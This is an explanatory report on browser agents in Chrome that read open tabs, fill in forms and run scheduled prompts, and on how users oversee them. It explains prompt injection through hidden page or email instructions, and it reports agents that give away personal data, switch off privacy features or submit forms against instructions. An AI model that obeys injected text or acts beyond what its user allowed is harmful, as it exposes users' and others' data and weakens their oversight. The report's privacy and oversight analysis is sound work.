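# Browser agents that read open tabs and run saved or scheduled prompts: how they work and how users oversee them

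## What these agents are and what overseeing them means

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and can click, type and navigate in a browser for a user. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey respondents who let language models answer for them, similarly defines these agents as systems that carry out multi-step tasks by interpreting a page and operating its buttons and fields. Google's Gemini in Chrome, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's ChatGPT extension all do this in Chrome, where many people also read their mail and do their banking. Users can also save an instruction in these products and run it again later. Oversight of such an agent means the user's ability to know what it reads and does, and to stop or correct it in time.

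### One comparison, done four ways

Suppose an analyst has three suppliers' product pages and a spreadsheet open. She wants to compare unit price, delivery time and minimum order.

She can do it by copying the relevant text from each page into a chatbot, asking for a comparison and typing the result into the spreadsheet. This is slow, but the chatbot works only from text she chose, and she enters every number in the spreadsheet herself.

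An analyst comparing three suppliers doesn't have to copy text from each page if her assistant can read her open tabs. She asks for the comparison, and the answer appears beside the page. For TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs*, a reviewer opened a weather forecast, a museum, a pizza restaurant and a hiking guide, then asked for a Saturday afternoon plan. ChatGPT put the hike before the forecast showers and the museum after lunch, because the museum stayed open later. With this kind of request, the analyst no longer knows exactly which text the assistant used. It may have missed a price table that only opens on a click, or included a fourth tab she had forgotten about.

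If the assistant also fills in the spreadsheet, a mistake ends up in a file that colleagues use, under her name, rather than staying in a chat window. This is close to an advertised use. iXBT's *ChatGPT научился работать с открытыми вкладками Chrome* (2026), a Russian report on an October 2026 update to the ChatGPT extension, lists a table of supplier data among its examples. It also mentions that a user can have the agent fill in a form but not submit it until the user confirms.

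Finally, she can write the instruction once and have the agent do all of this every Monday at eight, without her starting the run. One week a supplier switches from prices per unit to prices per box, and the agent enters the box price in the unit-price column. If the analyst is on leave, the first person to notice the error may be whoever places the order.

### The browser terms

A tab is one open page in a browser window. An extension is a small program that a user adds to the browser, and it can be given permission to read and change pages. Claude and ChatGPT work in Chrome through extensions, while Google builds Gemini into Chrome. Users talk to all three in a side panel, a strip at the edge of the window that stays open when they switch tabs.

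In a signed-in session, a site treats the browser as a logged-in user. When the user logs in, the site stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with each request, and the site uses it to recognize the user. An agent working in the same browser therefore acts with the user's rights and does not need the password. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the extension for tasks that need a signed-in session, on sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn or Salesforce. For public pages, it recommends a separate browser inside OpenAI's own app, which does not use the user's Chrome profile. The analyst's task could call for either, since list prices are public but the prices her company has negotiated probably require a login.

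The context is everything the model can work from at a given moment: the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, page text, screenshots and earlier messages. If the delivery times aren't in the context, the model can leave the column empty, look for them, or guess.

The agent processes page text and the user's request in the same context, which makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is text in a page, email or document that the agent takes as an instruction even though the user did not give it. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a user asks Claude to draft replies to some emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the others to an attacker.

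### The products, August 2025 to December 2026

Anthropic opened its pilot on 26 August 2025 to 1,000 subscribers of Max, then its most expensive individual plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) show how quickly it added the features needed for the analyst's Monday job: saved prompts on 16 September, work across several tabs on 29 September, and scheduled runs on 24 November. On 18 December Anthropic added recorded workflows, which Claude learns by watching the user perform the steps, and opened the beta to all paying subscribers. General availability on every paid plan came in August 2026. Since that release, an AI check approves actions it judges safe and in line with the request, unless the user switches back to approving them by hand.

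OpenAI began with a whole browser, Atlas. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (21 October 2025) described a Mac browser in which ChatGPT could see the current page and, in a preview for some paying users, click through pages to complete tasks. The agent could not download files or install extensions, and users could keep it out of their accounts by running it logged out. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users to save their bookmarks before Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch, and directed them to the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension.

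By then OpenAI was already moving into Chrome. Its coding agent, Codex, could work in Chrome tabs from 7 May 2026, Neowin reported, and the ChatGPT extension could refer to a user's open tabs from 30 July, according to Digital Trends. The update of 15 October 2026 added control of the browser. *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs* (Moon, 2026) covers the new ability to compare tabs. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, ChatGPT can read the tabs when the user tags Chrome in a chat, and in Work, its mode for longer tasks, it can also send messages, fill in forms and download files. Within a year, OpenAI's agent had moved from a new browser, where it could not download anything, to one that people already used, and had gained the ability to download files.

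Google instead added an agent to a browser that people already used. In January 2026, it launched auto browse, which carries out multi-step tasks in Chrome. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reported that auto browse was available only to US subscribers on the two more expensive plans and that, according to Google, it paused before making purchases or posting on social media. Skills, Google's name for saved prompts, followed on 14 April. Ismail (2026), in *Turn your best AI prompts into one-click tools in Chrome*, mentions that early testers used Skills to compare product specifications side by side across tabs, which is close to the analyst's task.

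Google introduced Gemini Spark, an agent for longer errands, in May and gave it access to Chrome on 30 July. 9to5Google explained that Spark had previously used a remote browser. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) announced in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that Spark could now use logged-in accounts and saved passwords with the user's permission, at first in the United States. Sood (2026) reported in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* that auto browse reached Android phones in the United States on 18 August.

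Since October, Google has mostly changed names and prices. Kerns (2026) noted in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* that a button marked "Task" had replaced the Spark name in the mobile app. Google made the renamed agent free in six countries in November, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*. By December it was free in over 190 countries and territories, excluding the European Union, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026). Auto browse still needs a subscription, but on 4 December Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*.

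Besides these three, Perplexity offers Comet, a browser with its own agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of deployed agents, gave Comet its highest autonomy rating and found that it proceeds without approval steps once the user has started it. The ChatGPT extension can run in Microsoft Edge, Brave and Opera, while Claude in Chrome ran only in Chrome at its general release. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested how websites can recognise such agents, including Meta's Manus and two open-source projects, Browser Use and Skyvern.

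### Who uses them, and for what

The largest usage study, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), analysed hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with the Comet browser and its assistant. Five of its six authors work at Perplexity, which makes Comet, and the sixth is at Harvard. Personal use made up about 55% of requests to the agent, professional use 30% and educational use 16%, according to figures EMARKETER took from the study (they total 101% because of rounding). By subject, 36% of requests concerned productivity and workflow and 21% learning and research, according to TechDefused's *AI agents are becoming thinking partners at work*. Shopping, which product demonstrations often feature, made up 10%.

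DAIR.AI's summary, *AI Agent Adoption Study*, reports that workers in digital technology made up 28% of the agent's adopters, and that adoption was higher in richer countries and among people with more education, so its users were not a cross-section of internet users. Over time, users also moved from media and travel towards more demanding subjects.

None of this measures the share of work tasks that people hand to a browser agent. The 30% is a share of requests to one product, and it combines people who delegate one task in a hundred with people who delegate half their working day. A log of requests also doesn't show whether the agent finished the job or whether anybody checked. The study came out in December 2025, before auto browse existed and long before Google offered a free agent, so its early adopters may have little in common with the users of late 2026.

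Studies of agents in general do not fill the gap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) used automated classifiers to categorise how individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own staff used Codex, and warns that the staff are not typical of other workplaces. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 software tools that agents can call, and cites an earlier finding that programming accounted for 58% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models. The Comet figures are very different, probably more because of who was counted than because of what agents are good for. The Chrome Web Store listing for the ChatGPT extension showed about 7 million users in October 2026, but that number includes people who only ask it questions.

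There is better evidence on how newcomers cope. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) asked people who had never used an agent to do tasks with Manus or OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent. Most praised the results, sometimes even when the task had failed. But many did not know what the agent could do, how much detail it needed, or what they were supposed to do while it worked.

### Three questions about a run

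That last uncertainty is about oversight, and it becomes easier to handle when split into three questions that a user can ask about any run:

- What did the agent read?
- What did it do?
- Could the user have stopped or corrected it in time?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. When the analyst pasted the text herself, she knew what the chatbot had read. Once the agent reads the tabs, she needs to know which ones it opened and how much of each it read. Source citations help with part of this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) had twelve participants try different ways of displaying a web agent's work, and one objected that citations only let users check along the path the agent had already chosen. For example, the analyst could use a citation to confirm that a price came from the supplier's page, but it wouldn't show her that the same page had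 a discount table further down.

The analyst also needs to check what the agent did, because it can read the right price and still write it into the wrong row. Its closing message that the spreadsheet is complete is not enough, since the model wrote that message and may have repeated the mistake. The analyst needs the spreadsheet itself, preferably with its earlier version, or some record of the clicks and keystrokes. Such errors can happen without an attacker. In December 2025 The Verge tested several AI browsers and, according to The Decoder, found none that performed complex tasks reliably. The agents had trouble finding emails and ordering shoes. Models have improved a great deal since, so the test is a poor guide to failure rates in late 2026, but it still illustrates the kinds of ordinary mistakes agents make.

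Whether the user could have stepped in depends on timing and on the kind of action. A wrong cell is easy to fix on Tuesday if nobody ordered from the spreadsheet on Monday afternoon, but a sent email can't be fixed that way. Google's Mac app for Gemini, which gained control of websites and other programs in November 2026, shows a live preview of the agent's work and lets the user pause it or approve actions beforehand, according to The News International's *Google adds AI-powered computer use to Gemini app on macOS*. That covers much of what an analyst needs when she is at her desk, but nobody watches the preview during the Monday run. She then has only the limits she set in advance, any point at which the agent stops and waits for her, and whatever she can still undo when she gets back.

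## How an agent reads open tabs

When the analyst asks for her comparison, the model that answers usually runs on the company's servers and cannot see her browser, so software has to turn each page into text or images for it. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the start of a loop. The software describes the current page to the model, the model replies with an action such as a click, the software carries it out, and the loop repeats until the task is over. A plain question about a page may need only the first step.

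The description given to the model can contain a list of tabs, the text or structure of a page, and screenshots. Depending on which of these it includes, the model may receive information the analyst never saw and lack information that was visible on her screen.

### From the page to the model

The tab list gives an agent the least to read. An extension with the right permission can get the title and address of every open tab from Chrome, and the model can then pick the tabs that look relevant. Titles and addresses reveal a fair amount. A webmail tab may show the subject line of an email, and the address of a search page usually contains the search terms. But they are a poor guide to a page's content, so the agent may skip a relevant supplier's page if its title is only "Catalogue".

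To read a page's content, the agent needs the page's text or structure. The browser turns a page's code into a tree of headings, paragraphs, buttons and form fields, called the document object model (DOM). An extension can run a small script in the page to copy the text or the whole tree. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* listed the "scripting" permission for this purpose.

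Such a copy can include text that the analyst hasn't seen on the screen, such as the bottom of a page they never scrolled to, earlier messages in an email thread, and text hidden by the site's styling. Attackers can put instructions in that hidden text. A discount table that opens on a click may already be in the tree, in which case the agent can read it without clicking. But some sites fetch the table only after the click, so a copy made before then doesn't include the discounts.

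How much of a page an assistant copies depends on its maker. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) recorded what ten AI assistant extensions for Chrome sent from the same twenty websites. Harpa copied the full page structure on all twenty. TinaMind took only the part visible in the window and often got even the visible numbers wrong. Merlin also copied what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax authority's refund page. When asked for a summary, Perplexity's extension sent just the page's address, and Perplexity's server fetched the page. That server was not logged in as the user, so it could not read private pages. This would protect the analyst's inbox, but it would also prevent the assistant from reading her company's negotiated prices.

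Vekaria and colleagues found that the assistants' copies also left out shadow elements, which are parts of a page that a site keeps in a separate tree. As a result, titles on Netflix, preferences on Tinder and transaction amounts at Chase bank were wrong or missing. An assistant that reads only text will also miss a price shown in an image.

A screenshot fills some of these gaps because it shows the page as a person would see it, with charts, pictures and pop-ups. It normally ends at the edge of the window, so the agent has to scroll to see the rest, and a model can misread small type. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, as of November 2026, Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and everything visible there becomes part of the conversation. If the analyst has a supplier's email open in her inbox, the screenshot could also include the subject lines of emails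 from other people.

In August 2026, Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* explained that when a user shares a Google Workspace page, such as a Google Doc, Gemini may also go directly to the user's Workspace account. It can then use the whole document, which improves its answers about long documents but means that the user may be sharing text the tab hasn't loaded.

Browsers follow the same-origin policy, an important web protection that stops a script on one website from reading another website's protected data. As *AgentTell* (2026) points out, the policy does not prevent an agent from carrying information from one site to another in its context. The analyst's comparison depends on the agent combining text from several tabs in this way, but the same context could hold one supplier's confidential offer while the agent types into another supplier's contact form.

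### Choosing the tabs

All three main products can read the page beside the chat. They differ in how users can add other tabs or leave one out.

| Product and date of the documentation | The tab in front | Other tabs | Leaving a tab out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome, August 2026 | Gemini gets it by default when the user opens the panel | The user picks up to ten from a list, or types @ and the tab's name | The user removes that tab in the panel |
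| Claude in Chrome, September and November 2026 | Claude captures it when the user opens the panel | The user drags them into Claude's tab group | The user keeps it out of the group and does not open the panel on it |
| ChatGPT extension, June to October 2026 | The user can ask about it in a chat beside the page | ChatGPT gets access when the user tags Chrome | The user declines or blocks the whole website |

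Google gives the finest control, but each new chat shares the current tab again unless the user turns off "Share current tab by default" in Chrome's settings. A user who forgets this may share a tab by accident. The default also affects saved prompts, which Google calls Skills. According to Google's *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience* in June 2026, a Skill reads the tab the user has in front. To run her supplier comparison as a Skill, the analyst has to share the other suppliers' tabs too, and if she starts it from the wrong tab, Gemini applies her instructions to the wrong page.

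Users can see which tabs are in Claude's tab group, but they may overlook what Claude captures when they open the panel. Anthropic warns that Claude takes screenshots of the active tab at that point, and advises users not to open the extension while sensitive information is on screen. If a user opens the panel before switching to the page they want to share, Claude will already have captured the previous page.

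ChatGPT's access is broader. Once the user tags Chrome, ChatGPT can also access tabs she is not looking at, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ya puede leer y controlar las pestañas abiertas en Chrome* (2026), a Spanish-language report that draws on OpenAI's documentation. TechRadar's reviewer told ChatGPT to look at all his open tabs. OpenAI's posts about the October update did not go into permissions or privacy controls, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Can Now Fill Out Forms And Send Messages In Chrome* (2026).

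In June 2026, OpenAI's agent asked for approval once per website, and the user could allow the site for the current chat, allow it permanently or decline. Users could also keep lists of allowed and blocked sites. OpenAI's documentation describes no way to select or deselect individual tabs. In August, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* directed users to a list of allowed websites, and after the October update, Business Today's *ChatGPT takes on Google Gemini in Chrome with new AI features* again described approval by website.

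Suppose the analyst has two tabs open on the same webmail site, one with a supplier's offer and the other with a colleague's sick note. Approval is given per website, so it covers both tabs. She can name the tab she wants in her request, and ChatGPT will probably keep to it, but nothing enforces that instruction. Blocking the site would also block the offer, so it is simpler to close the tab with the sick note.

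Google has tested looser forms of sharing. Android Authority found an option that shares every tab in a group with Gemini and follows changes to the group, so Gemini could also get tabs the user adds later without a separate decision. In June 2026, Windows Report's *Chrome lets Google AI Mode automatically access open tabs* described a setting in Canary, Chrome's test version, that automatically shares relevant tabs from the current window in every conversation with AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search. Users can exclude websites through a list called "Never share these sites", but they have to think beforehand of every site they want to keep private. Features in Canary do not always reach ordinary users.

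### Who enforces the limits

The permission prompt for installing one of the extensions covers far more than a few tabs. In June 2026, the prompt for OpenAI's extension could include "Read and change all your data on all websites", along with access to bookmarks, downloads and browsing history. Anthropic listed fifteen permissions in September, including "debugger", which lets Claude click, type and take screenshots.

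Chrome enforces this outer limit. An extension can use only the capabilities the user has granted, but it can then use them on almost any site without another prompt from Chrome. Each company builds narrower limits into its own product. For example, OpenAI requires approval by website, and Anthropic's rule, as of November 2026, is that Claude stays off adult sites and known piracy sites and asks for permission before it opens financial ones. If a product's check fails, or the company loosens a rule in an update, Chrome's permissions would not block the extension, because the user agreed to the wider access when she installed it.

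In June, OpenAI's settings included an option to always allow browser content, marked "Elevated Risk". Once a user turned it on, the agent no longer asked before using websites, and she was left with only her blocklist and the very broad permission from Chrome.

Gemini in Chrome has no extension to install, so Google both writes the rules and makes the browser that enforces them. The user opts in the first time and then manages Gemini under "AI innovations" in Chrome's settings. Keeping everything in one place is simpler for the user, but it leaves no second company involved. I wouldn't give that difference much weight, because Chrome's prompt for the extensions covers nearly everything at once.

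At work, an administrator can add limits that the analyst cannot remove. Anthropic recommends that organisations with sensitive data use a restrictive list of approved sites. Claude in Chrome is off by default in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on health information. Even after an owner turns it on, it cannot open any sites until the owner allows some.

### Browsing history

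Open tabs show what a person is doing now, while her browsing history can show what she has been doing for weeks, including pages she closed because she was finished with them. The history permission that OpenAI's extension requested in June covered all of the user's signed-in devices, so a search the analyst made on her phone on Sunday could turn up in a work task on Monday.

OpenAI's agent has to ask for separate permission each time it wants to use browsing history. The permission applies only to that request, and the user cannot choose to always allow it. Infobae reported in October that the extension still asked explicitly. OpenAI says it requires this because history can contain internal addresses and search terms, and relevant entries can end up in the model's context, where a malicious page could get the agent to copy them somewhere else. Anthropic's September list has no separate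 permission for browsing history.

OpenAI's rule covers Chrome's history. Two other ChatGPT features are separate. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT could search the history of its desktop app's browser whenever a task needed an earlier page. Computer History, which OpenAI described in August, collects activity from apps and websites the user chooses so that ChatGPT can find earlier work. It is off by default and requires a qualifying Mac account. On business plans, an administrator must consent first.

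### What the user can see

Each product marks tabs in some way. As of August 2026, a shared tab in Gemini in Chrome has a check mark in the list and a glowing underline in the tab bar. In spoken conversations, a button shows how many tabs the user is sharing, according to Google's *Go Live with Gemini in Chrome*, and one command stops sharing them all. Claude's tabs sit in a group with its own colour, so users can tell them from their personal browsing. In June, OpenAI also kept each task's tabs in a Chrome tab group, but its documentation described no mark for an ordinary tab that the agent only reads.

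These signs only partly show what the agent read. The analyst can see in the tab bar that a fourth tab is glowing, but she can't see how much of the page Gemini read, or that it got the rest of a document from her Workspace account. A glowing tab may be one that Gemini has read or one that it only could read, because Google describes the glow both as the sign that Gemini is using a page and as something that disappears when the user stops sharing the tab.

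The signs also show only which tabs are shared now. Android Authority noted that Gemini continues the same conversation when the user changes tabs, so the user can compare the new page with the previous one. If the user removes a tab after Gemini has answered from it, the glow goes away, but what Gemini wrote about the page stays in the chat. A new chat starts without those answers but shares the current tab again by default.

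Google has also tested a plainer notice for AI Mode. Venkat's *Chrome Now Warns Users When AI Mode Shares Tab Content With Google* reports that a message in Chrome Canary told users, before they asked anything, that the contents and addresses of shared tabs go to Google. The notice is most useful at that point because a highlighted tab might otherwise suggest that the reading takes place inside the browser.

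### What the companies keep

OpenAI gave the most specific description in June. The company stores browser activity that becomes part of the agent's context, such as page text, screenshots, summaries and tool calls, but not a separate, complete record of what the agent does in Chrome. OpenAI may therefore have a copy of anything the agent read, but the extension should not send it a copy of a page the agent never opened.

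Anthropic saves side panel sessions to the user's history, and the user can reopen them on other devices. As of November 2026, the AI check that screens Claude's actions can see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can also keep that screenshot in its record of the check. Anthropic's safety guide does not specify how long it keeps the screenshot, or whether deleting the session also deletes it.

None of these help pages gives a retention period in days, and they differ in how much they explain about training. OpenAI applies the user's ordinary ChatGPT and Codex data controls to whatever the agent processes. For its retired browser, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* guide to data controls described a separate switch that let users choose whether the pages they browsed could be used for training, but only if they had already agreed to help improve the models. OpenAI's June documentation for the extension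 mentions no such switch. Users who allow training on their chats should probably assume that this includes any page text in them.

TheNote's *Use the Gemini in Chrome AI browsing assistant, now generally available*, which appears to repost a Google notice, reports that Google does not use business customers' content to train models outside their own domain without permission. It also reports that Google blocks Gemini in Chrome for customers who have signed its HIPAA agreement. These terms apply to organisations, so they would not cover the analyst's private Google account just because she uses it for work.

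### What independent audits found

Vekaria and colleagues checked the network traffic of ten popular extensions, including Sider, Monica, Merlin and Perplexity's, rather than relying on company descriptions. To do this, they routed a laptop's traffic through a program that could decrypt and record everything the browser sent. With each extension, they visited ten public sites and ten private ones, logging in to the private sites with their own accounts. On each site, they asked for a summary and then asked a follow-up question about something on the page. The study did not include any of the three main products in this comparison.

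Several assistants sent medical records, grades and full email threads to their makers' servers. Harpa collected all the health records, student data and personal messages in the test, despite a promise on its Chrome Web Store page not to collect or sell user data. Merlin sent the user's questions to Google Analytics, which many websites use to measure their audience. Harpa and the extension Copilot: AI Assistant stored the whole chat history in the browser and sent it with every new question. Vekaria and colleagues found no sign that any of the ten assistants tracked scrolling or clicks while the user was not using them, although some responded automatically to a web search.

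The researchers also tested whether the assistants built a profile of the user. They posed as a wealthy young man from southern California with an interest in horses, revealed these details through searches, browsing or summaries, and then asked the assistant yes-or-no questions about him. After searches, four assistants had picked up all five attributes, and some also used them in a new tab. Perplexity's showed hardly any sign of this. The researchers repeated each test three times and kept the majority answer to reduce the effect of chance. Some correct answers may still have been guesses, since Sider and Monica answered "yes" on age and interests even without the hints.

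Ukani and colleagues tested eight agents that take actions, including an early version of Claude in Chrome, Comet, and ChatGPT Agent, which worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers. They made fifteen measurements and counted only risks that a person would not face when using the underlying browser without the agent. In one set of tests, they asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a website they had built. One linked page hid the price until the visitor entered an email address, to test whether the agent would give away personal information to finish its task.

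Researchers found thirty privacy vulnerabilities, with at least one in every agent they tested. Some agents had switched off browser privacy features, and others entered sensitive personal information into form fields. The vulnerabilities vary widely in severity, so the total is of little use for ranking products. Some developers saw no cause for concern, while others gave the reports their second-highest priority.

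Neither audit establishes what the current products collect. The first dates from March 2025 and the second from December 2025, when Claude in Chrome was still in testing, and neither covers Gemini in Chrome or the ChatGPT extension. Newer tests of this kind would still be limited, because researchers can record what leaves a laptop but cannot see what happens on a company's servers afterwards. Vekaria and colleagues, for example, deleted the chat history between experiments but could not tell whether the companies had deleted their copies too.

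### Other people's information

The analyst can decide to share her own data, but an open inbox also contains her colleagues' messages, and a supplier's offer may be confidential between the two companies. Nobody asks the people who wrote these when an agent reads the tab, and they don't see the glow or the coloured group, which appears only on the analyst's screen.

Vekaria and colleagues argue that some of the data collection they recorded violated two US laws, HIPAA for health records and FERPA for student records. The traffic clearly shows that the data left the browser, but the legal conclusion is less certain because HIPAA mainly binds health providers, insurers and their contractors, and FERPA binds schools. A patient who asks an extension to summarise her own record may fall outside both laws. HIPAA is more likely to apply when a nurse does the same with a patient's record.

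The companies put most of this responsibility on the user. Anthropic warns that screenshots can include private information belonging to others, and strongly advises against using Claude on sites that contain other people's personal information or in work accounts with sensitive company data. Taken literally, that advice would rule out most inboxes, yet Anthropic's introduction to the product advertises built-in knowledge of Gmail and Slack, a workplace messaging service.

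OpenAI is similarly inconsistent. Its August guide tells users of Computer History to pause collection during communications unless the people involved have agreed. It also suggests taking a picture of a Slack conversation and asking ChatGPT what the group decided, but doesn't mention asking for the group's permission. The difference between one picture and continuous collection matters, but both send colleagues' words to OpenAI.

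The analyst can reduce the problem by using a separate Chrome profile without her sensitive accounts, as Anthropic recommends. The agent then can't read her colleagues' emails. The supplier's offer is harder to deal with, because the agent needs it for the comparison and it probably includes a sales representative's name and phone number.

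## How an agent acts in signed-in tabs

Suppose the analyst has chosen a supplier and needs a formal quote. She is already logged in to the supplier's customer portal, which has a quote request form. She has the offer open in one tab and the form in another, and she asks the agent to fill in the product, quantity, delivery address and delivery date, and to stop before submitting.

In a similar test for TechRadar's *ChatGPT has a new Chrome integration*, a reviewer asked ChatGPT to fill in the registration form for a free webinar, and also told it not to submit the form. ChatGPT paused to ask which industry category he wanted. He still thought his final check was essential, because even a small mistake in such a form can be more annoying than filling it in by hand.

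### One form, step by step

The agent fills in the form by repeatedly observing the page and acting on it until it finishes, fails or stops to ask the user. Researchers who test agents usually limit the number of steps. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes such a limit in OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop test tasks.

The agent observes the two tabs by capturing their text, a screenshot or both. Suppose the offer gives the delivery date as 03/04/2027. The supplier means 3 April, but the model reads it as 4 March. At this point, the agent has not changed anything on the portal.

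The model then replies with an action, such as clicking at a certain position, typing, scrolling or switching tabs. Here it has misread the date, so it types 4 March into the date field. The portal would reject an impossible date such as 31 February, but it accepts 4 March. Leaving a field alone can be just as wrong. If the portal has already filled in the company's old warehouse as the delivery address, the agent may skip that field because it isn't empty.

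To carry out the action in Chrome, an extension uses the browser's debugging interface to send clicks and keystrokes to the page. Developers normally use this interface to inspect and test pages. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, works this way, and according to its *Chrome extension* guide, so do the extensions from Anthropic and OpenAI. While OpenClaw is in control, Chrome shows a dismissible banner with the words "started debugging this browser". The banner shows that an extension is controlling the browser, but not what the extension is doing.

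Even a well-chosen click can miss its target if the page changes after the screenshot. For example, a cookie notice may push the form down, so a click meant for the quantity field lands on something else. The risk grows when the agent sends several actions at once. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on long web tasks, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged about two actions per reply and once sent 24. The model often predicted what the page would look like next instead of checking. This saves time, but if an unexpected pop-up opens after the first action, the remaining keystrokes may go to the wrong place.

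The agent has a chance to catch all this in its next observation. Suppose the portal sells only in multiples of twelve and shows an error message at the top of the form, outside the screenshot. An agent that doesn't scroll up will carry on with a form that the portal will reject. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

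Finally, the agent has to recognise when to stop. If the portal labels its last button "Continue", the agent may take it for a link to the next page and submit the form despite the analyst's instruction not to. Some products require confirmation before certain actions, but that only helps if the product recognises that the button submits the form. The analyst can fix a wrong date in a few seconds before the form is submitted, but afterwards the supplier has a written request from her company for delivery on 4 March.

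### Tools that a site provides

Under WebMCP, a proposed web standard, a website can also offer the agent a list of tools, each of which performs a particular operation, so that the agent doesn't have to click through the page. The supplier's portal might offer a tool that creates a quote request from a product number, quantity, address and date. The agent would call the tool with those four values instead of finding the fields on the screen.

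ChatGPT can use such tools in the browser inside its desktop app, but not in Chrome, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. (OpenAI's help pages for its built-in and cloud browsers are undated, but they describe the products of 2026.) A grey arrow in the address bar means the page offers tools, and it turns blue while ChatGPT is using one. The user can click the arrow to see what each tool does, whether it can make changes, and which tools ChatGPT used recently. A tool works only on the page that provides it, and only while that page is open.

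Site tools prevent missed clicks but not misreadings. If the model misreads a date, it will pass the wrong date to the tool. Site tools can also make it harder for users to see what an agent could do. When an agent clicks through a page, the buttons show roughly what actions are available, but OpenAI warns that site tools may offer functions that are not on the page, which creates new risks of data leaks and prompt injection. ChatGPT checks the tool and the information it would receive before each call, and users can switch site tools off in the browser settings.

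### Acting with the user's rights

In a signed-in session, the agent's requests reach the portal under the analyst's account. This is true even on sites that can recognise agents.

An agent acting in a signed-in tab has every right the account has, including those it doesn't need for the task. If a user can place orders on a portal as well as request quotes, so can the agent. The user can tell the agent not to order anything, and the agent's maker can require confirmation before purchases, but the portal will not enforce either limit because the account is allowed to order.

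Anything the agent sends also goes out in her name. If it writes to the supplier through the portal or her webmail, the message appears to come from her, with no sign that an agent wrote it unless this is stated in the text. If the agent accepts a price in that message, her company may have trouble explaining that nobody intended to accept it.

Some of the harm comes from actions the user asked for. In tests for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a much longer successor to OSWorld from the research group XLANG Lab, an agent had to upload a software project to GitLab, a site for sharing code. It uploaded the project, including a file that contained a secret access key. GitLab accepted the file because the account had permission to upload it.

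An agent can also use the wrong account. Many people are signed in to both a personal and a work account on the same site. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* advises users to check which account is active before letting ChatGPT continue, but this is easy to forget. In TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension*, the reviewer wasn't watching the whole time and worried about not noticing a login to an account.

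In September 2026, Claude could request a login from the password manager 1Password, in a beta version for Macs. The user approves each request with a fingerprint or face scan, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to Claude. The Decoder reported in January that Google's auto browse could also log in through Google's password manager. Keeping the password from the model prevents the model from revealing it later. But once logged in, the agent can do as much in the account as if the user had typed the password.

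### Where the browser runs

An agent can work in the user's own browser, in a separate browser inside a desktop app, or in a browser on the company's computers. OpenAI offers all three.

| | The user's own Chrome | Browser in the desktop app | Cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available logins | Every site where the user is signed in with that Chrome profile | Sites where the user has signed in within the app | Sites where the user has signed in through ChatGPT's sign-in form |
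| What the user can watch | The agent's tabs, live | The same live page that the agent is using | Progress in the chat, and the live browser through a link |
| How the user takes over | She uses the tab herself | She uses the page herself | She opens the link on a phone or computer |
| What has to stay on | The computer and Chrome | The computer and the app | Neither |

The analyst's own Chrome needs the least preparation, because she is already logged in to the portal. She is probably also logged in to her email, her calendar and perhaps her bank, which the agent may be able to reach too if the product's site permissions allow it. She can watch the agent work or switch to another tab. Anthropic says Claude keeps going as long as Chrome is open, and can notify her when it needs permission or has finished. If she wants to correct a field herself, she should stop the agent first, or they may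 both type into the same form.

In the desktop app's browser, she would have to log in to the portal again, but a mistake there couldn't spread to her email unless she had logged in to that too. She and ChatGPT see the same page, and she can mark an element on it and leave a comment for ChatGPT to act on. In September 2026, Anthropic was introducing a similar browser for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork uses this browser by default unless the user already has Claude in Chrome.

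The cloud browser can keep working after the user shuts their laptop. It starts without any of the user's cookies, saved passwords or open tabs. When it reaches a login page, it pauses and shows the user a sign-in form, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Another AI model first checks the request for signs of phishing. The password then goes straight to the cloud browser. The agent's model doesn't see it, and ChatGPT doesn't store it.

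The login stays in the cloud browser after the task, so the user doesn't have to sign in every time. An analyst who signs in to the portal for one quote leaves a logged-in browser on OpenAI's servers until the session expires or she deletes the site's cookies in ChatGPT's settings. Some sites also block cloud browsers, even if those sites work normally on her laptop. Google's Spark has moved in the opposite direction, from a remote browser to the user's own Chrome.

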